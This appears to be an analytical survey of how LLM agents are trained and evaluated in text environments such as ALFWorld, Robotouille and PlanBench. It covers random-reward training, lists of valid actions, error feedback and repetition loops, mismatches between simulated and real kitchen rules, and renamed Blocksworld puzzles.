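Che and colleagues made this comparison as part of an audit of world-model training, in which a model practises predicting what the environment will print after an action. The idea is that an agent that can foresee the results of its actions will choose better ones. One such method, RWML, had raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%, with the agent shown the list of valid actions.

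To find out whether better prediction caused the gain, Che and colleagues trained three versions of the model on 20,000 recorded steps from ALFWorld games. The model read the history and the latest action, then wrote a prediction of the next observation. It made eight predictions for each step, and training made the rewarded ones more likely. The versions differed only in the reward:

- **True observations.** A prediction earned a reward if it was similar enough to what the environment had really printed.
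- **Mismatched observations.** The software compared the prediction with the observation from some other step, so the model learned to predict the wrong thing.
- **Coin flips.** Each prediction had a 50% chance of a reward, whatever it contained.

A separate language model then judged how often each version predicted the effect of an action correctly.

| | Correct predictions | Success with list | Failed actions with list | Success without list | Failed actions without list |
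|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8% | 11.5% | 63.3% | 0.02% | 98.4% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 19.4% | 9.0% | 65.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.3% | 14.5% | 49.6% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 19.5% | 14.3% | 55.7% |

With the list, training on true observations raised the success rate by 26 points, and training with coin-flip rewards raised it by 19. A reward with no information about the environment therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain. Without the list, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three, and the model trained to make wrong predictions did about as well as the one trained on coin flips.

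On average, coin flips push the model in no particular direction, so its improvement must come from some side effect of the training procedure. Che and colleagues don't identify that side effect, but they report that, with the list, the untrained model spent 25% of its steps repeating a cycle of observations and actions, versus 2% for the coin-flip model. The coin-flip model also wrote longer reasoning and compared alternatives more often.

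Most importantly, the coin-flip model wasted fewer steps. It averaged 25 steps per attempt, of which about 20 had an effect, while the untrained model averaged 29, of which about 11 did. An agent with nearly twice as many effective steps finds more mugs, even if it doesn't plan any better.

An agent can predict that an action will fail and still take it. In one case, an agent trained on mismatched observations was holding an apple in front of an open microwave with an egg inside. It reasoned that heating the apple there wouldn't work, considered the stove, and then decided to try the microwave "just in case". One command heated the apple, and the agent completed the task in 14 steps.

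When shown the list of valid actions, the model trained on true observations succeeded more often on a single attempt than the coin-flip model did. Over 64 attempts, though, the coin-flip model solved 87% of the games at least once, compared with 84% for the model trained on true observations.

Che and colleagues also shuffled the rewards within each group of eight predictions, so a prediction could get the reward earned by another. When the agent was shown the list, shuffling lowered success from 37.3% to 28.4% with true observations as targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% with mismatched ones. Rewards that depend on what the model wrote therefore seem to help, even when the target is wrong. The error estimates reflect variation between games, not between training runs, so another run could change the smaller gaps.

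The results were similar in two other environments. In ScienceWorld, where the agents were not shown a list of valid actions, every version succeeded in less than 2% of attempts, but the coin-flip model solved 32 of 200 tasks at least once, compared with 19 for the untrained model. On VisualWebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks in which the agent sees screenshots, coin-flip training raised the number of tasks solved at least once from 70 to 80 out of 201.

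These results make it harder to credit a gain to better planning when a paper compares a model only before and after training. Part of the gain may come from fewer malformed commands and fewer loops. But the same 7B model reached about 91% with GiGPO, which rewarded it for winning games, and only 30% with coin-flip rewards. So the doubt applies mainly to improvements of 20 points or so on a weak model, which an uninformative reward can also produce.

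### A list does not guarantee valid actions

Agents still make invalid moves when shown a list of valid actions. The untrained model failed to act on 63% of its steps with the list in its prompt, and the trained models failed on 14% to 38%. The highest rates among the trained models came from a different training method, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has already seen the answer. In each failed step, either the reply contained no usable command or ALFWorld would not carry out the command at that moment.

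One reason Tan and colleagues gave for scoring actions instead of letting models write them was that most models, especially those with fewer than 65 billion parameters, can't exactly follow restrictions on actions in a prompt. That was in 2024, and the 7B model in the audit is small by current standards, so these failure rates shouldn't be applied to the strongest models of 2026. They do show that an agent can have the list and still make invalid moves. A paper that reports the failed-action rate lets readers check how often this happens.

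### Should a benchmark include the list?

The main argument for a list is that it separates deciding what to do from guessing how to phrase it. A person who wants to heat a mug doesn't fail because they said "warm" instead of "heat". ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" whether the action or its wording is wrong, so a sensible agent can abandon a good plan after one misspelled command. Without the list, the untrained 7B model's score was too close to zero to reveal any difference in planning ability.

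The argument against showing the list is that it removes some of the planning that a benchmark is supposed to test. Planning includes knowing that a microwave must be within reach, or that an agent can't take a second object while its hands are full. With a list, the agent doesn't have to work this out at any step, and a robot in a real kitchen won't have a list unless somebody builds a system to produce it. The agent can also take cues from what is listed. If it carries a mug to the microwave out of habit, it will see the heating command in the list.

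A compromise is to describe the commands in the prompt without saying which are currently valid, as Che and colleagues did when they left out the list. The agent then doesn't have to guess the verbs but must still keep track of the preconditions. This is still very hard for a weak model. Even the best of the trained 7B models succeeded in only about 15% of attempts, less than half its success rate with the list.

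Stronger models probably depend on the list much less. Most of the best models in TALES solved every ALFWorld game without one, so they can evidently word the commands correctly, although the generous step limit allowed many failed attempts.

The effect of a list is harder to predict for models such as GPT Luna and Gemma-4-26B, which solved most of the simple tasks but few or none of the heating tasks. Running them with no help, then with a description of the commands, and then with the full list would show where they go wrong. If the description alone fixed the heating tasks, the models had only lacked the command vocabulary. If they needed the full list, they were probably losing track of the state or the preconditions. If they still failed with the list, poor planning would be the most likely explanation.

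## What does error feedback do to an agent's behaviour?

Agents issue many commands that don't work, even when the prompt lists the valid actions. What they do next depends partly on error feedback, the message the environment prints after a failed action. An agent that tries to open a locked drawer, for example, has only this message to go on.

### Four kinds of feedback

Suppose an agent is standing at a countertop and types "examine drawer 1", which works only at the drawer. An environment could reply in four ways:

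| Kind of feedback | Sample reply | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | On the countertop 1, you see a mug 1. | Nothing, unless it notices that the description hasn't changed |
| Bare failure notice | Nothing happens. | The command failed or had no effect |
| Notice of an invalid command | The action 'examine drawer 1' is not valid. | The environment rejected the command |
| Explanation of the unmet precondition | You need to first go to drawer 1 before you can examine it. | It has to walk to the drawer |

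When an action fails, ALFWorld prints only "Nothing happens", which is easy to misread. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation*, found that agents take this message to mean that nothing is there. An agent that misreads it at a drawer may rule out that drawer and make the same mistake at the next one.

Robotouille prints a notice that the command was invalid, which prevents the misreading but doesn't help the agent find the right command. In one run that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe, the potato soup was ready in a pot on the stove, and the robot stood beside it holding an empty bowl. GPT-4o tried to transfer the soup to the bowl and got a notice that the action was invalid. In Robotouille the robot has to pick up the pot to pour the soup, which it can't do while holding a bowl, so it needed to put the bowl down somewhere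 else, come back for the pot, carry it to the bowl and pour. The list of valid actions didn't help much either, since it contained only places to walk to and the option of doing nothing.

### Why agents repeat failed commands

A deterministic agent gives the same output for the same input. If a failed command changes nothing and the environment's reply adds no information, the agent's next input is almost the same as its last, so it tends to repeat the command.

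BUTLER, the original ALFWorld agent, could get stuck repeating a failed command. Its input included the goal, the opening description, the latest observation and a short queue of recent observations without duplicates, so a second "Nothing happens" added nothing to the queue. BUTLER also kept a numerical summary of the episode so far, which did change, but often not enough to produce a different command.

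The retry rule that Shridhar and colleagues added worked around this by trying alternative commands. Without it, BUTLER's success rate on seen games fell from 40% to 19%. They also trained a separate agent for each of the six task types, and removing the rule lowered the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On unseen Cool & Place games, for example, it fell from 100% to 76%. The exception was Pick Two & Place in seen rooms, where removing the rule raised the score by two games out of 24. The alternatives gave BUTLER no information about why a command had failed, so the whole gain came from trying a different command.

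A language model's input does change after a failure, because the transcript now includes the failed command and the error message. One would expect this to make the command less likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect in six small language models. Let C be the transcript before the attempt, a the command that fails and o the error message. The "corrective gain" is

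G = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C, a, o)

where p is the probability that the model writes the command. G is positive if the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the command. It was negative for all six models. On average, the log-probability rose by 1.03 per token, which multiplies the odds of each token by e^1.03 ≈ 2.8. When the model had four commands to choose from, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

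To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't mention success or failure. The failed command was still in the transcript, and its presence alone produced 83% of the effect. Language models tend to copy text that is already in their context. The error message made repetition slightly less likely in one of the two environments, but it was too weak to counteract this tendency.

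This explains which remedies worked:

- Replacing the failed command with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.
- Adding an instruction not to repeat the command didn't reduce repetition.
- Deleting the failed attempt and starting again from the earlier transcript made exact repetition 2.6 times as common. The agent was back in the situation that had produced the mistake, so it made the mistake again.

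These experiments tested tool calls and program repair rather than kitchen tasks, and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. The copying effect was weaker in the larger models, so the figures shouldn't be applied to the strongest models of 2026. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) discusses a related tendency, frequency bias, in which a model repeats whichever action appears most often in its context. An agent that has typed the same failed command five times would be especially prone to repeating it.

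### The cost of a failure later in the episode

A failed command can also affect decisions many steps later. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld. The model succeeded in 40.1% of attempts with no failed commands, but in only 6.7% of attempts where failed commands and their replies made up at least 40% of the transcript. This doesn't show that the errors caused the failures, because harder games lead to more of both.

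The researchers stopped the agent partway through a game, edited its transcript and let it continue from the same state with the same number of steps left. In some runs they added failed commands and the game's replies. In others they added an equal number of neutral turns of the same length. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with an unedited transcript.

| Edit | A quarter of the way through | Halfway through |
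|---|---|---|
| One failure added | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| One neutral turn added | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Three failures added | −8.2 | −8.8 |
| Three neutral turns added | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| One failure deleted | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| Two failures deleted | +20.0 | +13.6 |

Failures hurt performance more than neutral text did, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. With three added turns, about two thirds of the loss came from the longer transcript. The large gains from deleting two failures are harder to interpret because they come only from games in which the agent had already failed at least twice, and because deleting text also shortens the transcript.

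Deleting failures helped here, but in Gumaan's tests it increased repetition. This may be because Gumaan sent the model back to the exact point where it had made the mistake, whereas in a half-finished ALFWorld game the agent may have taken several steps since the failure.

Stronger models had the same pattern in unedited games. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of its error-free ALFWorld attempts and 33.3% of those with errors. Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with an extra reward for commands that work. It reached 41.2% on ALFWorld, compared with 31.2% when trained on success alone. The 31.2% is a weak baseline, because training on success alone had not improved the model, and GiGPO brought a model of similar size to about 91%.

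Loops are also common outside household tasks. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model tried to open a lockbox by moving its joints. The larger the share of repeated action sequences in an attempt, the less likely it was to succeed (a correlation of −0.69). When a joint doesn't move, the box stays the same, so the model gets the same observation again.

### Changing one message

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of an explanation by changing a single reply in ALFWorld. When the agent tried to examine a receptacle from too far away, the new reply told it to go to the receptacle first. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on the unseen games rose from 13.4% (18 games) to 31.3% (42 games). The prompt invited the agent to begin by examining its surroundings, so the agent probably made this mistake often.

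They then built ALIGN, a system that finds and fixes such problems automatically. One language model reads transcripts of failed training games, guesses which rules the agent has misunderstood, and tests each guess by playing the game. Another model then writes a program that sits between the agent and the environment. It adds a list of rules to the prompt at the start and replaces the environment's unhelpful replies during the game. The rules of the game stay the same. Liu and colleagues used only training games to build the program and didn't change it during testing.

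The test used five agents, all based on Qwen2.5-7B. To choose commands, one agent answers directly, one uses ReAct, one takes a majority vote over several answers, one criticises and revises its answer, and one first splits the task into subtasks.

| Agent | Original ALFWorld | With ALIGN | ALIGN without the opening rules | ALIGN without the new replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 13.4% | 60.5% | 51.5% | 26.9% |
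| ReAct | 19.4% | 63.4% | 58.2% | 45.5% |
| Majority vote | 11.9% | 69.4% | 67.9% | 23.1% |
| Self-criticism | 3.7% | 40.3% | 32.8% | 6.0% |
| Subtasks | 9.7% | 53.0% | 42.5% | 26.1% |

Removing the new replies lowered scores by 32 points on average, while removing the opening rules lowered them by only seven. Explaining a mistake when it happened therefore helped much more than giving the same kind of information at the start. Agents also got stuck less with ALIGN, as the share of their commands in runs of two or more consecutive failures fell from 80% to 29%.

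Explanations also improved the direct agent's score more than the other kinds of help that Liu and colleagues tried. The agent scored 44.0% with a list of all valid actions at every step and 44.8% with ReAct's worked examples. It scored 47.0% with an interface that PhD students had designed by hand, even though that interface moved the agent to the right place before each action.

Inaccurate messages can be worse than none. When Liu and colleagues left out the step in which ALIGN tests its guesses, the success rate rose to 22.4% after the first round of changes and fell to 0% after the second. They attribute this to language models being unreliable at diagnosing such problems and writing the code in one try.

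### Which agents benefit?

GPT-4.1, a stronger model, had less to gain from ALIGN but still went from 73.9% to 93.3%. Without ALIGN, it solved every Pick & Place and Pick Two & Place game but only three of the 23 heating games. With ALIGN, it solved 18 of them.

GPT Luna and Gemma-4-26B had a similar weakness, possibly because they lacked information about the heating command. That can't explain GPT-4.1's failure, because its prompt described the command as "heat (object) with (receptacle)". GPT-4.1 may instead have lacked information about the conditions required for the command to work.

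ALIGN raised the score of the 7B model trained with GiGPO only from 89.6% to 92.5% when the model used its training prompt. With the direct agent's prompt, the same model scored 35.0% without ALIGN and 56.0% with it, so its performance still depended on the prompt it was trained with.

An interface built around one model's mistakes may not suit another. Liu and colleagues gave the interface they had developed with Qwen2.5-7B to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Llama improved from 59.0% to 76.9% with the subtask method but fell from 53.0% to 43.3% when it chose commands directly, although a drop of that size could be chance. One known problem is that models word their mistakes differently. Qwen2.5 writes "use desklamp 1", which the interface recognises, while Qwen3-8B writes "use desklamp 1 on" followed by an object, which it doesn't.

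Agents also differ in whether they learn from an explanation. Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf*, built a text household that returns a specific message for each kind of failure. The agent can walk only between connected rooms, and every room description lists the connections. All the models they tested sometimes tried to go straight to a distant room.

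The better models stopped repeating an invalid action after the first error message. Claude 3.5, for example, tried once to go from the bedroom to a hallway that wasn't connected to it, then respected the rule for the rest of the episode. Weaker models made the same mistake many times in one episode. Jordan and colleagues don't report how often each model did this, but all the models received the same messages, so an explanation alone isn't enough to stop every model from repeating a mistake.

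### Recovery in Robotouille

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked at GPT-4o's failed ReAct runs in which breaking a kitchen rule was the main cause of failure. They checked whether the agent ever recovered from the violation and whether it then repeated the mistake.

| | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs caused by a rule violation | 17 | 52 |
| Runs in which the agent recovered | 10 | 21 |
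| Recovered and didn't repeat the mistake | 9 | 12 |

The GPT-4o agent recovered in 59% of the synchronous runs and 40% of the asynchronous ones. The difference has a standard error of about 14 points, so it may be due to chance. These figures probably understate how well the agent recovers, because they leave out every run in which it recovered and then succeeded.

The definition of a repeated mistake is lenient, however, because it covers only the same action at the same type of station. An agent that learned to clear the cutting board and then broke the same rule at the stove would not count as repeating its mistake.

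GPT-4o's prompt also contained only its latest reasoning and action, so the agent lost a lesson from five steps ago unless it had restated it at every step since. The trial behind this choice compared eight versions on nine problems. The two versions with no history solved one problem each, while the two that kept the last observation, reasoning and action solved two and three. Differences this small could easily be chance. None of the eight versions kept the whole transcript, so the trial can't show whether a long record of past failures would help the agent or distract it.

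### Loops without error messages

Some loops produce no error messages. In another experiment, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeated the rules of the kitchen to GPT-4o before every action. In one run, the agent was trying to cook chicken, but all the stoves were occupied. It picked up a slice of bread from a stove to make room, then put the bread back on the empty stove to free its hands, and kept repeating these two steps.

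Both actions were valid, so the program had no error to report. The agent followed each rule but didn't consider what it would need to do next. Robotouille's count of repeated transitions does capture this kind of loop, and GiG's loop warnings are designed to give feedback in this situation.

### When cut food becomes uncut

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested how GPT-4o responds to failures it didn't cause. In this version of Robotouille, a cut ingredient could become uncut again, with a probability of 33% and at most once per kitchen. They ran ten kitchens for each of the six synchronous tasks that involve cutting.

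| Task | Normal kitchen | Food can revert |
|---|---|---|
| Lettuce sandwich | 80% | 10% |
| Lettuce tomato sandwich | 80% | 20% |
| Lettuce tomato cheeseburger | 50% | 0% |
| Two lettuce chicken sandwiches | 30% | 10% |
| Two lettuce tomato burgers | 20% | 10% |
| Burger, chicken sandwich | 20% | 0% |
| Average of the six rows | 47% | 8% |

The paper reports totals of 56% and 1%, which don't match its rows. Dividing the sum of the first column by five tasks instead of six gives 56%.

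The drop is far too large to be chance. It is also too large for the 33% probability to apply just once per kitchen, because that would have affected only a third of the kitchens and left the average above 30% or so. The food probably had a new chance to revert at each step until it did.

GPT-4o mostly succeeded when the food reverted straight away, while the robot was still at the cutting board and could keep cutting. If the food reverted later, the agent had to notice a change in the description of the kitchen and go back. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that language models can't effectively use feedback while generating text.

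The step limit may explain some of the drop, however. A lettuce sandwich takes 14 steps, so the usual limit of 1.5 times the optimum leaves seven to spare. If the lettuce reverts when it is already on the bread, the robot needs nine more steps to pick it up, walk to the board, put it down, cut it three times, pick it up again, walk back and stack it. Even a perfect agent would have failed in that case if the limit stayed the same.

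### A second attempt with notes

Reflexion's notes give feedback on a whole failed run instead of a single command. Success on the asynchronous tasks rose from 11% to 17% with these notes, no more than would be expected from a second attempt without them. The six additional successes came from four tasks, three of which GPT-4o had already solved at least once. The four tasks that include onion soup or a soup with other dishes still had no successes.

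### What does a helpful message do to the measurement?

ALFWorld's "Nothing happens" message is arguably a flaw. In a real kitchen, someone who tries to open a microwave from across the room can see why it isn't working. An agent that fails because it lacks this information may still be a good planner.

But a good enough explanation can also replace planning. Suppose an agent needs to heat a mug and knows nothing about preconditions. It starts with the action it ultimately wants:

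| Command | Reply |
|---|---|
| heat mug 1 with microwave 1 | You need to be holding mug 1. |
| take mug 1 from countertop 1 | You need to go to countertop 1 first. |
| go to countertop 1 | You arrive at countertop 1. |
| take mug 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the mug 1. |
| heat mug 1 with microwave 1 | You need to go to microwave 1 first. |
| go to microwave 1 | You arrive at microwave 1. |
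| heat mug 1 with microwave 1 | You heat the mug 1. |

The agent tries an action without thinking ahead, and the error replies lead it back to what has to happen first. Some planning programs search for a plan in the same backward order. The agent uses seven commands instead of four, a negligible difference with a limit of 50 steps.

Liu and colleagues checked whether their messages revealed too much. They accepted a message if it depended only on the current state and the attempted command, and contained nothing about the goal. Of ALIGN's 122 messages for ALFWorld, 116 met this standard, and the other six were general encouragement to explore. In the other three benchmarks, 21 of 190 messages revealed too much, for example by including a recipe for mixing paint. This standard rules out hints about the goal, but every reply in the example above would pass.

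Liu and colleagues also point out that agents visited more places with ALIGN. The direct agent visited an average of 5.4 different locations per game, up from 3.4. They take this as evidence that the messages made the environment clearer without making the tasks easier. But an agent that gets stuck less will visit more places whether or not the tasks became easier.

The generated programs also sometimes do more than explain. Across all four benchmarks, they pass commands to the environment in 87 places, and in 17 of these they add a harmless check or a navigation step that the agent didn't ask for. An added navigation step does a small part of the agent's work.

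Comparing different kinds of help can show what a model lacks. With the original replies, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B scored similarly, at 13.4% and 15.7%. Liu and colleagues gave both models a manual from AutoManual, an earlier project, with a general procedure for each type of task. The manual raised Qwen3-8B to 52.2% but Qwen2.5-7B only to 29.1%. ALIGN's explanations helped Qwen2.5-7B more, raising it to 60.5% and Qwen3-8B to 47.8%. So Qwen2.5-7B's main difficulty was getting its commands to work rather than choosing what to do, while Qwen3-8B gained slightly more from the manual than from the explanations. ALIGN had developed its messages with Qwen2.5-7B, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

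A benchmark with explanatory messages can still test whether an agent knows the preconditions if it also reports how many commands failed. In the example above, the agent would get the full success score, but its three failed commands out of seven would show that it was relying on the messages.

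## What happens when the simulated rules differ from those of a real kitchen?

Many of the rules that agents break in these environments don't exist in a real kitchen. For example, Robotouille's one-item rule keeps the robot from cutting two onions on one board, so an agent that plans to do this gets stuck, though the plan would work in a real kitchen. Breaking this rule accounts for about half of GPT-4o's failures on the asynchronous tasks, so what those scores mean depends on whether breaking it counts as poor planning.

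### Where the rules depart from reality

| Environment | Simulated rule | What a cook would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Robotouille | A station must hold a single item before the robot can use it | Two onions fit on one board |
| Robotouille | The robot serves soup by picking up the pot and pouring | A cook can hold the bowl and ladle soup into it |
| Robotouille | Meat left on the stove never burns | It burns |
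| ALFWorld | One command heats a mug that the agent is holding | The mug goes into the microwave first |
| ALFWorld | Objects fit into receptacles whatever their size | A large pot doesn't fit in a small microwave |
| ALFWorld | The agent must pick up a book before it can examine it | Anyone can look at a book lying on a bed |

A rule more lenient than reality can inflate a score. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the text game lets the agent put a large pot in a microwave, so the agent gets full credit for a plan that would fail in the visual simulator. Rules stricter than reality lower scores, because sensible actions fail.

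ALFWorld heats a mug with a single command, which makes the task easier than in a real kitchen, but the command works only while the agent is holding the mug. An agent that puts the mug in the microwave, as a person would, has to take it out again before heating it. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 solved only three of the 23 heating games with ALFWorld's original replies, although the scores alone don't show whether it does.

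ALFWorld has few surprising rules. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that writes down rules about its environment and checks them against what happens. The agent confirmed the general household rules, such as needing an empty hand to take something, during the first type of task. Each later type added at most one new rule, for heating, cooling or cleaning, which the agent confirmed within a few games.

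Robotouille's one-item rule matters more often when its kitchens are shuffled. In the example kitchens shown by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, a top bun sits on the cutting board, a tomato in the sink and a slice of bread on a stove. The robot can't cut anything on that board until it has moved the bun, whereas a cook could push the bun aside.

### Robotouille's four kinds of failure

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's failed ReAct runs by the part of the Markov decision process that the agent got wrong. This gives four categories, each with an example from a failed run:

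| Category | The agent misunderstands | Example | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | what is currently true | It takes a raw chicken breast to be cooked | 3.8% with action failures | 9.1% with action failures |
| Action | which commands exist | It keeps trying to "transfer" soup into a bowl | (see above) | (see above) |
| Transition rules | what an action needs or does | It stacks one onion on another to cut them | 32.1% | 56.8% |
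| Goal | what the finished dish is | It plans a double cheeseburger without buns | 64.1% | 34.1% |

The one-item rule alone accounts for 24.5% of the synchronous failures (13 of 53 runs) and 53.4% of the asynchronous ones (about 47 of 89).

The onion example comes from a soup that needs three cut onions. GPT-4o was holding one onion at a board that already held another, and it decided to put its onion on top of the other and cut. Robotouille needs a stacking command for building sandwiches, so the stacking probably succeeded. The agent would have had trouble only when it tried to cut.

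Some failures fit more than one category, so the researchers had to decide which cause ended the run. If the agent misunderstood the goal and also broke a rule, they counted a rule failure if it never recovered from the violation and a goal failure otherwise. Some runs in the rule category would therefore have failed anyway, because the agent was making the wrong dish.

When an ingredient was left unprepared, the label depended on the agent's written reasoning. The run counted as a state failure if the agent wrote that the chicken was already cooked, and as a goal failure if the agent never mentioned cooking.

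The one-item share also understates the effect of unfamiliar rules. The soup example is in the action category, but it too comes from a difference between Robotouille and a real kitchen. A cook who wants soup in a bowl wouldn't expect "transfer" to fail and "pour" to work.

GPT-4o broke rules that were in its prompt. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues think this happened because language models know the rules of the real world very well but struggle to learn those of a new environment. They chose their four categories partly to show how a model carries its real-world knowledge into an unfamiliar setting. The categories record only which mistake the agent made, so a run in which GPT-4o overlooked an item on the board would get the same label as one in which it assumed the board could hold two items.

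### Two attempts to make the rules clearer

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave GPT-4o a fuller explanation of the rules on the three asynchronous sandwich tasks, which should help if it had broken them because the original prompt was too brief. Failures from the one-item rule fell from eight to four, but the success rate rose only from 30% to 40%. The researchers call that gain statistically insignificant, although they headline the finding "Stronger priors improve asynchronous performance". The fall in violations could also be due to chance.

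Each failed run gets only one label, and an agent that stops breaking one rule can still fail for another reason. In the runs with more detail, GPT-4o more often assumed that any meat on a stove was cooked. The researchers could have added a warning about that too, but they argue that this approach is impractical because an expert would have to write new warnings for every environment.

Li and colleagues' prompts for newer models already included advice about occupied stations, so those models' higher scores don't establish whether they would have followed the one-item rule without that advice.

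Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried repeating the rules before every action, but they give no success rate for this version. In it, GPT-4o got stuck in a loop, picking up a slice of bread from a stove and putting it back. Putting the bread on a table would have freed both the stove and the robot's hands.

This failure has little to do with unrealistic rules, because a real cook would also have to move a slice of bread off the burner before cooking the chicken there.

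### Are these planning failures?

The case for excusing the agent goes like this:

- The action would have worked in a real kitchen.
- The agent chose it because it knows how real kitchens work.
- An agent that reasons correctly from a wrong belief about the rules has planned well.

On this view, the one-item rule penalises sound knowledge, and Robotouille's asynchronous scores understate how well GPT-4o plans. The opposing case also has three premises:

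- The prompt stated the rule.
- Planning means finding actions that work under the rules that apply.
- Agents will have to follow local rules wherever people deploy them.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues are closer to the second view, concluding that language models need to get better at following the constraints of their environment.

#### Would the action have worked in a real kitchen?

How much the rule of one item per station differs from a real kitchen depends on the station. A real cutting board has room for two onions, and a fryer can hold chips and onion rings together. But a burner usually holds one pan, so the rule is close to reality at the stove. The published percentages combine violations at boards, stoves, fryers and sinks, so some of the 53.4% would be mistakes in a real kitchen too.

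Robotouille and ALFWorld both let the robot hold only one item at a time. This limit is reasonable for a robot with one arm, though not for a person with two hands.

#### Did real-world knowledge cause the mistake?

Experiments outside kitchen simulations show that prior knowledge can override a prompt. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked whether one event causes another, a question that guessing would answer correctly half the time.

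| Relation of the premise to what the model knows | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Excessive rain causes flooding | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | About 50% |

After the premise about deserts, for instance, the question was whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The correct answer combines the strange premise with ordinary knowledge about where cacti grow. The models were inconsistent, sometimes relying on the premise and sometimes on their own knowledge. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples of such reasoning helped only slightly.

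This makes it plausible that GPT-4o's knowledge of kitchens interfered with its ability to follow Robotouille's rules. The evidence is indirect, though, because a model answering questions about causes doesn't act in a kitchen or get error messages that could correct a wrong assumption. Yamin and colleagues also suggest that companies train their models to stick to known facts, which would make these models more reluctant to accept a false premise.

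However, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 could set common sense aside and follow the stated rules, at least in some plans. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025) had o1 write stories as plans in a symbolic world. In one plan, a parent takes medicine from a sick child in order to heal the child, even though the child intends to use it. This makes little sense in real life but was correct under the rules.

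Agents also break rules that don't conflict with anything they know. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, described planning problems in ordinary prose and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. One of their rules, that a server needs spare capacity before an agent can assign more work to it, is unsurprising. Violated preconditions still ended most of the failed episodes in which agents acted step by step, so unfamiliar rules can't fully explain such failures.

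#### Does planning include keeping to stated rules?

In classical planning, a plan must follow the simulated rules even when they are unrealistic. A plan is valid only if every action is applicable in the state where the agent takes it and the final state satisfies the goal. A planning program that ignored an unrealistic rule in its domain file would return invalid plans.

The assumption that the agent knew the rule holds for Robotouille but not for ALFWorld. No standard ALFWorld prompt explains that the mug must be in the agent's hand during heating, and neither does the reply to a failed attempt. An agent that doesn't already know the rule has to discover it by trial and error, so it can't avoid breaking the rule once, but that doesn't explain breaking it ten times.

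Some agents are much better than others at finding out what an environment contains and allows. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 steps to explore ALFWorld without a task and measured the share of places, objects and possible actions that each agent discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 found 96.8%, GPT-4.1 found 52.3% and Qwen2.5-7B found 19.3%.

A model trained only to complete tasks stopped exploring one bedroom after a single step, then described the environment using only general knowledge about households. A model also trained to explore spent 49 steps in the same bedroom and correctly reported that it could carry only one object at a time and examine only an object it was holding.

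#### Does deployment require it?

A robot working in a kitchen would face many rules that general knowledge doesn't cover, such as putting only one vegetable at a time in the slicing machine or keeping a certain board for raw meat. An agent that follows general habits instead of the rules it has been given would be a poor choice there, however well it plans otherwise.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues take the deployment argument further by ending a test episode after a single inapplicable action, because in a real system such an action could be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. They ran four models with six prompting strategies and three agent designs. The best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model wrote the whole plan at once, but no combination solved more than 40% when the model acted step by step.

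Acting step by step should never be harder than planning offline in this set-up, because an agent could ask for the full task description, write the same plan, and carry it out within the allowed number of calls. Instead, the agents changed the state far more often than they checked it.

This standard is stricter than Robotouille's, where breaking a rule uses up a step and the agent can try again. It suits some rules better than others. Trying to put a second onion on a cutting board is harmless, and an agent that tries, gets an error and clears the board has behaved much as a new cook would. A benchmark for deployment would need to separate harmless attempts like this from dangerous ones, which a count of rule violations in Robotouille doesn't do.

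### PlanBench and its renamed puzzles

PlanBench tests whether a model can plan from stated rules when its prior knowledge doesn't help. Valmeekam and colleagues published this set of formal planning puzzles in 2023. Many of the puzzles come from Blocksworld, where a robot hand must stack blocks in a given order. *AlgoPilot* (2026) lists Blocksworld's four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, and unstack one.

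PlanBench also contains a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and predicates but keeps every rule. Here is one action in both versions:

```
pick up a     needs:    a is clear, a is on the table, the hand is empty
              result:   the hand holds a

attack a      needs:    province a, planet a, harmony
              result:   pain a
```

"Province" means that nothing is on top of the block, "planet" that it is on the table, and "harmony" that the hand is empty. The two versions are equally hard for a planning program, but in the renamed one a language model can't use what it learned about blocks in training and has to work from the stated preconditions and effects.

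#### What renaming costs a model

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the same 40 Blocksworld problems in stages. At each stage, they gave the open model Qwen 2.5-72B the complete rules and checked its plans with a simulator.

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
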